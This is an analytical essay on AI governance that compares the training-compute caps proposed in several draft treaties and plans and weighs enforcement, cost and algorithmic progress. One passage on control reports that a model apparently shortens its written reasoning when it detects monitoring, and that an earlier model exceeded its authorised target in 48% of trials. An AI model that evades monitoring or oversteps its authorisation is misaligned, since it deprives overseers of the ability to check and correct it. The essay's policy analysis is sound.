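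This is a reasonable way to set a limit, but the same observation supports higher limits. The drafters also thought that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous, and the largest of those took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that by nine to account for two years of better methods gives a cap of about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The drafters' evidence is therefore compatible with any cap from 10²⁴ FLOP, or even less, up to this figure, which is more than 50 times higher. The choice within that range depends on how much margin a negotiator wants.

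The right level for the cap also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about unemployment might want to stop anyone from ever training a model more capable than today's best. The MIRI drafters mainly want to prevent superintelligence, a goal that would in principle allow some progress beyond today's best models. They still recommend staying below the frontier because they don't know how far above it the danger begins.

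The drafters describe the figures as guesses and say they aren't tied to them. Adopting the draft would mean "taking a gamble", as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts it, that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data available before the agreement. It would also mean betting that later secret research won't make 10²² FLOP enough, since nobody would monitor runs below that size.

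The cap is a guess, which is normal in a first draft, but it would have serious legal effects. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Article XII permits sanctions against a state or group that tries to do so and, in extreme cases, cyber or military attacks on its facilities. A government might reasonably ask for a better derivation of the number before accepting those consequences.

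The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is even less well justified. The drafters explain why they want a separate limit for models that already exist, but not why they set it at a tenth of the main cap. Epoch AI, writing after the release of GPT-5, found that the compute used in post-training to teach models to reason had grown much faster than pre-training compute, and that tripling it would soon mean roughly tripling total training compute. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the draft would allow further runs of at most one ten-thousandth of that amount.

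### The cap beside actual training runs

The MIRI drafters acknowledge that their cap is far below the training compute of 2025's frontier models, but note that it is only a little below that of some near-frontier models. They cite three models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-V3, its reasoning version DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table adds GPT-3 and two larger models. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a rough estimate explained below.

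| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10²⁷ | about 1,000 |

A developer who wanted to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training under the cap would have to stop after 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of the original data. The resulting model would be weaker but still useful.

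The leading companies no longer publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run by September 2026 would have been about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

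The hardware used provides a separate estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang, NVIDIA's head, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. Each performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If OpenAI achieved 40% utilisation for 90 days, the run used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 16-bit format or 1.6 × 10²⁷ in an 8-bit one. The 90 days are a guess, and the true figure could easily be half or double. A range of 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest runs of late 2026 fits both methods reasonably well.

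The chips that trained Astra would reach the cap in less than three hours at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. It would reach the cap in 11 minutes on the MIRI drafters' usual assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

The largest training runs therefore now use between 1,000 and 3,000 times as much compute as the cap allows, up from about 500 times in 2025. More models also exceed the cap than the 50 to 100 the drafters counted, a figure that is more than a year old and was probably too low even then. Epoch AI warns that its counts include only notable models whose compute it can estimate, and that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the real number could easily be four times as high.

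### Are existing models still "not yet dangerous"?

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained its thresholds, it said that the frontier models of 2025 "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". The drafters were thinking of AI that could permanently take control from humanity, or that could quickly lead to such AI by automating AI research. They also knew about lesser dangers. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI seemed to be speeding up work inside the companies. The drafters thought it plausible that AI systems would carry out frontier research on their own within a couple of years.

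About a year later, the judgement is harder to defend. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that OpenAI's Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown software flaws and devise new attacks on well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI responded by offering the full capabilities first to trusted security organisations and by monitoring the model's work more closely.

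Automated research also looks closer. After testing Astra, writers at the newsletter Latent Space concluded that the model can automate much of OpenAI's own AI engineering. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, but engineering was the part of research that took the most hours.

The evidence on control is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The test is based on an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. But 吕 reports that Astra is also harder to monitor, because it writes out less of its reasoning and may shorten it further when it detects monitoring. Astra's perfect score is less reassuring because it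 can sometimes detect that it is being monitored.

None of this shows that today's models could take over the world, and the drafters' judgement still holds in its narrowest sense. If models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP are not superintelligent, it is less likely that anyone could produce a superintelligence with a thousandth of that compute using the same methods, which is slightly encouraging for the cap. But the methods have improved. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves about as much as a run four times as large would have in August 2025, so the cap now permits new models at roughly the level of DeepSeek-R1.

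The draft's main problem is that it lets people go on using any model from before the agreement, including those above the cap. In 2025, this exempted systems the drafters considered safe. An agreement signed today would also exempt Astra, and each year of delay adds stronger models. Scher and colleagues write that their framework concentrates on training, and that governments would also have to control the use of any model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Negotiators starting now would probably need to add such controls, at least for models with Astra's cyberattack abilities.

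The 2023 treaty avoids this problem by banning the possession and use of every system above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the ban would eliminate nearly all the leading AI products. MIRI kept all its training thresholds unchanged when it summarised its draft in 2026.

### What the cap would cost

MIRI accepts that its draft agreement, which would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, would forgo beneficial AI, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In its view, even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs these losses. To reduce them, the agreement would keep existing models available and let the technical body authorise exceptions, including training runs above the cap, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Either the United States or China could veto an exception.

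The exceptions are narrower than they sound because they depend on a system's purpose, and the most useful recent systems have no single purpose. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The same model fills in tax forms and lays out circuit boards. Nobody could have trained it under a cap adopted in 2023, and an official would probably not have approved a run of 10²⁷ FLOP as "mathematics software". Miotti's point that the vast majority of AI development falls below the cap is true by number of projects, but much of the benefit comes from the few above it.

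Whether this objection succeeds depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who accepts the drafters' estimate of 10% will consider the lost benefits a small sacrifice, since people can still get them later. The sacrifice will not seem small to someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, especially if the halt lasts for decades and people die of diseases that better models might have helped to cure.

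### Whether 10²⁴ is still too high

The opposite objection is that training a superintelligence might take far fewer than 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody can rule this out, and the drafters' uncertainty means the cap could be too high as well as too low. If 30 years of human thought amount to 10²³ operations, as Moravec's figure for the brain implies, a sufficiently good method could in principle match a human adult with a tenth of the cap.

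The drafters' main protection is the monitored band. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list, so a developer could not openly apply a new, more efficient method at that scale. The technical body would also test models trained in the band to measure how much capability a given number of FLOP produces, and it could lower the thresholds if that capability began to rise.

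That early warning is useful, but it works only for people who submit to inspection. A group with a secret method would keep its runs below 10²² FLOP or do them on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues concede that approaches other than deep learning, the basis of all today's leading models, would probably need much less computing, and that the agreement would fail if they succeeded. In that case a lower cap would help little, and only controls on research would still offer protection.

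### Whether anyone could enforce it

One reader objected to the registration threshold on the grounds that a plan should not depend on a rule governments cannot enforce. The same objection applies to the training cap, where it is a reason to set a higher limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that 100,000 chips performing a 10²⁶ FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips performing a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

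Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations would legalize the training runs between those limits without making them any easier to detect. If those runs are harmless, the higher cap is better, because inspectors could concentrate on larger runs and governments would not discredit the agreement with a rule that people widely ignore. If they are dangerous, a rule that catches half the violators is better than no rule. Enforceability can therefore decide between the two caps only after someone has judged how dangerous the runs between them are, which nobody can currently do.

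A second reader of MIRI's explanation saw a political difficulty: governments might dismiss a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as extreme, because existing laws don't treat models trained with that much compute as advanced. The EU's AI Act presumes serious risks only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. The reader suspected that politicians had chosen these thresholds for feasibility rather than safety, and one of the drafters agreed that their own analysis could add something on safety.

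The comparison understates the gap, because the European and Californian thresholds trigger duties such as reporting and risk management, and neither law forbids a training run because of its size. The closest equivalent in the MIRI draft is the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, which is a thousand times lower than the European figure and ten thousand times lower than the Californian one.

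## The arguments for caps of 10^25 and 10^27 operations

The other proposals use higher numbers, closer to those in existing law. "Building the Pause Button" mentions 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times California's threshold.

### 10²⁵ in "Building the Pause Button"

Al Ramiah and colleagues take the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP from other proposals and give no derivation. They cite a forecast that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, but they don't translate that forecast into FLOP.

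Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the threshold as training methods improve. The panel would meet regularly, give new models a broad set of ability tests, and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less computing than before. If a score that took 10²⁵ FLOP one year took 4 × 10²⁴ the next, the panel would cut the threshold to about 4 × 10²⁴, or lower still to leave a substantial margin for errors in the tests.

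This procedure would keep the permitted level of capability roughly constant, but somebody still has to choose that level. One could reasonably argue for 10²⁵ operations because GPT-4 passed that figure in 2023, and people have now used models of its scale for more than three years without a catastrophe. But a ban on training above 10²⁵ would stop anyone from repeating the training of about 30 models that existed by 2025.

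### 10²⁷ in *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre posted the first version of *Keep the Future Human* in 2023 and the current one in March 2025. The current version's only reason for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, given in a footnote, is that no AI system had yet been trained with that much computing. The footnote adds that a better understanding of how capability grows with computing might justify raising or lowering the cap. This reason explains why the cap would have been easy to accept in 2025, but it doesn't explain why models below it would be safe.

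An earlier version of the essay proposed a lower cap and gave more reasoning. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and observed that the model could match typical people on a wide range of written tasks. A figure of around 10²⁵ might therefore mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. Aguirre also noted that a brain running at 10¹⁶ operations per second for 30 years would perform about 10²⁵ operations. The match between the two figures is weak evidence, because Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed is a hundred times lower and gives 10²³ operations.

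That version's worked example set the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's total. Aguirre warned in the same version that a tenfold difference in training could be like the difference between a three-year-old and a thirty-year-old, so even a fivefold margin looks generous. The 2025 version raised the cap to 10²⁷ without explaining the change.

A rule that the cap must stay above every existing model lets the cap rise with the frontier. The largest runs of late 2026 probably used between 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so someone applying the same rule today might well choose 10²⁸. Aguirre also calls for precaution and describes building systems first and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe as "a dangerous road", but the rule would let developers do this with any model between the frontier and the cap.

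Aguirre's cap is stricter than it looks because it counts all the computation that could have affected a model's output, including preparing the data, training any "teacher" model and running the finished model. A student model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be illegal if its teacher had used 9.5 × 10²⁶, because the total would exceed 10²⁷. Developers could leave out the computation used for trial models that people looked at and discarded.

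The count also includes operations from earlier AI systems, going back to the last point where a person made a significant change. If an AI wrote the training code for its successor and nobody revised it much, the successor's count would apparently include the first system's whole total. The cap would then become tighter as AI did more of the research. Aguirre doesn't discuss this effect, but it could be one of the scheme's more useful features if anyone could do the accounting.

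### 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*

The caps in the 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path* differ by the full factor of 1,000, even though Andrea Miotti helped write both.

*A Narrow Path* seeks a response to extinction risk that would work for at least 20 years. No fixed FLOP cap could do that alone if methods kept improving at the recent rate of about threefold a year. After 20 years, a given capability would take about 3.5 billion times fewer operations. To give the same protection, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁷ to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in five minutes. Progress may well slow before then, and the plan would also limit AI systems that improve themselves. But the plan's 20-year goal depends much more on those limits, and on later cuts to the cap, than on the starting figure.

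### What a developer would have to show

*Keep the Future Human* uses 10²⁵ FLOP only as a reporting threshold, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a licensing threshold. Developers would first send a regulator quarterly good-faith estimates and later send cryptographic proof of the computation behind each output.

Licensing in Aguirre's scheme depends on what a system can do. A system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy (carrying out long tasks without supervision), generality (handling tasks nobody trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts).

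| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm |
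| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In tier 3, the safety case would also have to show that people can control the system, that it resists malicious use and that nobody can remove its off switch. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in tier 1. Its developer would have had to report the training run but would not have needed permission for it.

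The tiers are hard to apply because a developer needs to know a model's tier before training, when nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities. This unpredictability is the main reason for using FLOP limits. A company could begin a run in good faith as tier 1 and finish with a tier 3 system. Regulators could reduce the problem by treating every general-purpose run above 10²⁵ FLOP as tier 3 unless the developer showed otherwise.

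Aguirre would also use legal liability as a deterrent. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Models at or below 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of the caps, would be exempt from this stricter liability. Aguirre accepts that lawsuits are the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters, but thinks governments could introduce liability quickly while they built a licensing system.

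*A Narrow Path* relies more on licences and bans. National regulators could stop training runs and permanently revoke licences, and a developer could release a model only with a valid safety case. In an emergency, the developer or the company supplying the computing could be told to shut the model down. One reader doubted that a company would act quickly when a shutdown would cost it money, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown and letting companies sue if it was needless, which seems better. The plan also needs regulators who are independent of politicians, which would be hard in China.

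Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* but expects it to need even more political will, because it would send all frontier development through a single international body. A reader of the 2023 treaty saw a dilemma in exempting any such body from a cap. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects. But the international body shouldn't exceed the cap either if it is so high that nobody can be sure doing so is safe. The dilemma is less severe if the body is much more careful than a private company, but the body's supporters would have to show that it is.

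### Why limit speed as well

A cap on training does not limit how a developer uses the finished model. The same model can run on one server or on 100,000 chips, and with more chips it can work faster, in more copies, or for longer on each problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether using more computing to run a model could make it dangerous.

Aguirre argues for a speed limit mainly to preserve human control. A chief executive can keep a general grasp of a large company, but probably not if everyone else in it works a hundred times faster. People supervising a very fast AI system would be in the same position, even if it was no cleverer than they were.

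In the earlier version of the essay, Aguirre used this idea to calculate an example limit. He took a leaked estimate that GPT-4 needed 560 trillion operations per token and assumed that human thought runs at about seven tokens per second. Matching that pace takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He set the example limit at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at which GPT-4 would produce 18 tokens per second, about two and a half times the human rate.

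The 2025 limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is 10,000 times higher. It would allow the same model to produce about 180,000 tokens per second, enough for 25,000 copies working at human speed. Aguirre doesn't give a reason for the increase, but part of it may reflect a wider scope, since the limit now covers a whole system of connected networks instead of a single network. A limit this high can no longer keep AI at a pace people can follow, though it would restrict the size of an AI workforce acting as one system.

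Governments could enforce a speed limit by restricting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, or by requiring a minimum delay between successive steps of a large computation. An owner could try to evade the limit by describing one system as several. Inspectors would have to judge whether the parts were really separate, which is harder than counting chips.

### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which general-purpose models get extra attention. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce any serious risks and report major incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent for quick revision. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts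 military AI and does nothing to prevent the development of superintelligence.

The revoked US Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This threshold was 1,000 times lower because the order's drafters thought biological models could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Aguirre takes a similar view and would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and could not act by itself.

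The order's reporting threshold for data centres, 10²⁰ operations per second, equals Aguirre's speed cap. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points to a loophole in one provision. The 10²⁶ threshold applied only if the training took place in a single data centre of that size, so a developer could avoid it by spreading the work over several smaller sites.

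Neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues say they took their figures from these laws. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest, since they describe 10²⁵ as already in circulation and name the EU and US thresholds as precedents for using FLOP. Aguirre calls the American reporting rule a slightly weaker version of the one in *Keep the Future Human*, but doesn't credit the order as the source of any number. The match at 10²⁰ could be a coincidence.

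Even if the caps were taken from these laws, that would do little to justify them, because the legal thresholds only trigger duties. If a reporting threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, officials can still investigate a dangerous model by other means. Mistakes in a prohibition do far more harm. A legislature may reasonably accept 10²⁵ operations as a reporting threshold without taking a view on whether larger models should exist.

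### The case for a high cap

The best argument for a high cap is that governments could enforce it. The table uses MIRI's estimate that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $1 million in 2025, and applies the same price per operation to larger runs. The third column shows how long a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take to reach each cap, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed. A site of that size is about the smallest that investigators can reliably find.

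| Cap (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the cap | Time for a hidden site to reach it | Known models above it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1 million | 28 hours | 50 to 100 |
| 10²⁵ | $10 million | 12 days | About 30 |
| 10²⁷ | $1 billion | 3.2 years | None |

Few organisations can spend $1 billion on a training run, and a run that large requires buildings that show up in satellite images. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a handful of companies and leave universities and small firms alone.

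A high cap would also preserve more of AI's benefits. In 2025, it would have left all existing models legal and allowed companies to improve on them. Aguirre argues that people can get most of what they want from AI with models below the cap, and that narrow scientific systems often need very little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. This is a good argument for having a cap, but not for a high one, because AlphaFold would also be legal under a cap of 10²⁴.

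A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably also be easier to agree on. Aguirre's plan starts with the United States, which would ask companies to stop runs above the cap while urging other governments to do the same, and could lift the pause if those governments refused. When Aguirre proposed this in 2025, no company would have had to give up a product. That advantage has since shrunk, because GPT-6 Astra probably used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

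### The case against it

A cap of 10²⁷ operations would have allowed nearly everything companies have trained so far, including models close in size to Astra, which can already attack well-protected computer systems. Anyone who thinks today's models are close to dangerous should want a lower cap.

A high cap also does almost nothing to slow research into better training methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the computing used to develop a range of past innovations and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028, among those that need significant computing, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. A cap of 10²⁴ might therefore obstruct about half of these innovations, but a cap of 10²⁷ is a thousand times the median, so developers would keep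 finding ways to build stronger models under it.

The practical advantages would fade too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity will grow a hundredfold by 2030. If the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, the rate Aguirre cites, a $1 billion run will cost about $170 million after five years and $28 million after ten. Many more organisations could then reach the cap, and governments would have to lower it or police more organisations. Lowering it would be politically harder than setting it low at the start, because companies would by then have products and customers that depended on larger runs.

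### What the factor of 1,000 depends on

The choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP matters for safety only if the danger begins between them. Either cap would prevent a superintelligence that took 10³⁰ FLOP to train, with the lower one only giving up more of AI's benefits, and neither would prevent one that took 10²² FLOP. Today's largest models are not superintelligent, so with current methods the danger probably begins above 10²⁷ FLOP. This is the best evidence for the higher cap, and it wasn't available when Aguirre proposed that cap.

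The evidence will become outdated as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP using today's methods after a little over six years. At the rate of two and a half times a year that Aguirre cites from image recognition, it would take seven and a half years. Supporters of the high cap therefore have to assume either that governments will keep lowering it or that dangerous systems would still require several orders of magnitude more compute.

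*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that if fine-tuning can make an existing model dangerous, governments need to control even small amounts of computing. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Aguirre instead counts fine-tuning toward the model's running total, so the owner of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could use another 10²⁶ on it, a thousand times what MIRI would allow.

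The caps also serve different purposes in their plans. In the MIRI draft, the training cap and the restrictions on research are among the main barriers to superintelligence. Aguirre describes the 10²⁷ cap as a backstop and concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent highly disruptive AI unless the limit is quite low. His plan relies on licensing and liability to control models below the cap, so a government that adopted the cap without them would get much less protection than he intended.

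## What the limits leave uncounted

AI could become more capable even if a government enforced every limit in these drafts, because the limits don't cover how good the training method is or how much work the finished model does. The drafters left some things out deliberately. Others are missing because nobody can measure them well enough for a treaty, and a few omissions look like mistakes.

The MIRI draft has more companion rules than the others. The table shows which of them bears on each omission.

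| Not counted | Reason | Companion rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods and data | Hard to measure | Restrictions on research; a list of approved techniques |
| Running finished models | Choice, partly because it is hard to monitor | Monitoring of declared facilities, with no limit on the amount |
| Text that models write for training other models | Apparent oversight | Approved techniques, in runs above 10²² FLOP |
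| Models from before the agreement | Difficulty for public models, choice for private ones | Post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP |
| Clusters below 16 H100-equivalents | Choice, partly because they are hard to find | Ban on combining them; monitoring of sales |
| Consumer processors | Apparent oversight | A definition still to come |
| Authorised exceptions | Choice | Case-by-case approval |

### Better training methods and data

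The threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a formula to language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of its training data and its date, so they could calculate how much less computing a later developer needed to reach the same error. The computing needed halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year.

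Most of the drafters acknowledge the problem. Miotti, like Al Ramiah and colleagues, would lower the limit as methods improve. That works only for a while, because the registration threshold has to fall too. If it had to fall threefold a year, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to a single chip after two and a half years.

Chips are getting cheaper as well. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more AI chip performance each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training a model to a given capability by a factor of about 4.5 each year, so a model that costs $1 million to train now would cost about $11,000 in three years.

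Some newer estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, equivalent to 2.8- to 4-fold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who was lead author on the original estimate, guesses that the true figure is now about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

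The highest figures come from MIRI, the institute that wrote the treaty. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year in an average with subjective weights. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

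"Catch-up" progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Reproducing an ability is easier than reaching a new level, partly because a developer can train on the outputs of a stronger model. The catch-up rate is therefore a better guide to how soon a training run under the cap could match today's frontier than to when one could produce a superintelligence. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given test score reasonable, but thought the post overestimated progress in the methods themselves.

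The data behind all these figures are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured the same kind of decline directly and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, using a method it calls quite unreliable. Ho accepts that one of his estimates might be up to nine times too fast, because it assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given time. The table shows how much depends on the rate of decline.

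| Gain per year | What a 10²⁴ run matches after two years | The 16-chip threshold after one year | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches one of 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 10 years |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 | 3.9 years |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 1.6 | 3 years |
| 20× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 | 2.3 years |

If Ho's guess of tenfold is right, the MIRI draft's cap would permit models as capable as Grok 4 in less than three years, unless something slowed progress.

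A cap on training compute might slow algorithmic progress without any further rule. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from larger training runs and relatively little from a stream of new ideas. Its evidence includes a comparison of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Because innovations of this kind improve efficiency more in larger runs, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also stop that part of the progress.

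This is encouraging for a low cap, but the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models extrapolate from there by five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks most of the gain comes from better data, which developers now filter heavily, buy from specialist firms or generate with other models. A cap on FLOP gives developers a strong reason to spend more on data.

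### Restricting research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research into better or more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled, and controlled work could continue under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research.

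The drafters want the ban because of sudden improvements as well as gradual progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. If methods improve threefold every year, the technical body can see the agreement weakening and respond, but a single large improvement might come without warning.

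The second companion rule restricts runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement. The draft counts selecting and generating data as methods, so the list could restrict those to older techniques too. This rule is probably easier to enforce than the research ban, because inspectors would read the code and data before approving a run, while enforcing the ban would require them to find out what people are working on.

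To enforce the ban, each government would create an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

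The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Whether that law violates freedom of speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The drafters also cite American export rules that held back private work on cryptography until 1996, which show that a government can restrict mathematics for a time but may give up.

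The ban's boundary would be hard to draw. Article VIII permits research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities, but its examples include "scientific discovery", which could describe a very general system. The article doesn't mention alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, although the halt is supposed to give that research time. Some alignment research also makes models more useful, so the technical body would have to rule on it case by case. If Ho is right about the importance of data work, much of the progress comes from people who write and check training examples, and interviews with AI researchers would miss most of them.

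Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. They expect the research ban to work mainly because most researchers want legal, respectable jobs. That seems right for open research, and ending publication alone would slow the field considerably, though nobody has measured by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans on falling thresholds as a subject for future work.

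The draft depends on the ban working extremely well. If the ban stretched three years of progress over nine, methods would improve 1.44-fold a year, and the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to a single chip after about seven and a half years. That is much longer than the two and a half years it would take without the slowdown, but the drafters want an agreement that could last for decades.

### Running finished models

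Aguirre's cap counts inference, the computation a finished model performs when somebody uses it. The MIRI draft's cap leaves it out, as does the 2023 treaty, which counts only the computing needed to develop a system. The treaty gives no reason for the omission, and it predates inference becoming a major way to improve results.

The uncounted amounts can be large. A single GB200 NVL72 cabinet, equivalent to about 182 H100s, would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations if it generated text for a year at 20% of its rated speed. That is more than the MIRI draft allows for any training run. The draft would require the cabinet to be in a monitored facility, but it sets no limit on this work.

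Owners can use those operations to serve more people or to get better answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often produce a better answer. Writing these steps doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't training under the draft's definition.

Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference outside the caps, partly because they thought it much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. As of August 2025, they wrote, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. But they said governments would have to control inference too if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running or could do a substantial part of AI development.

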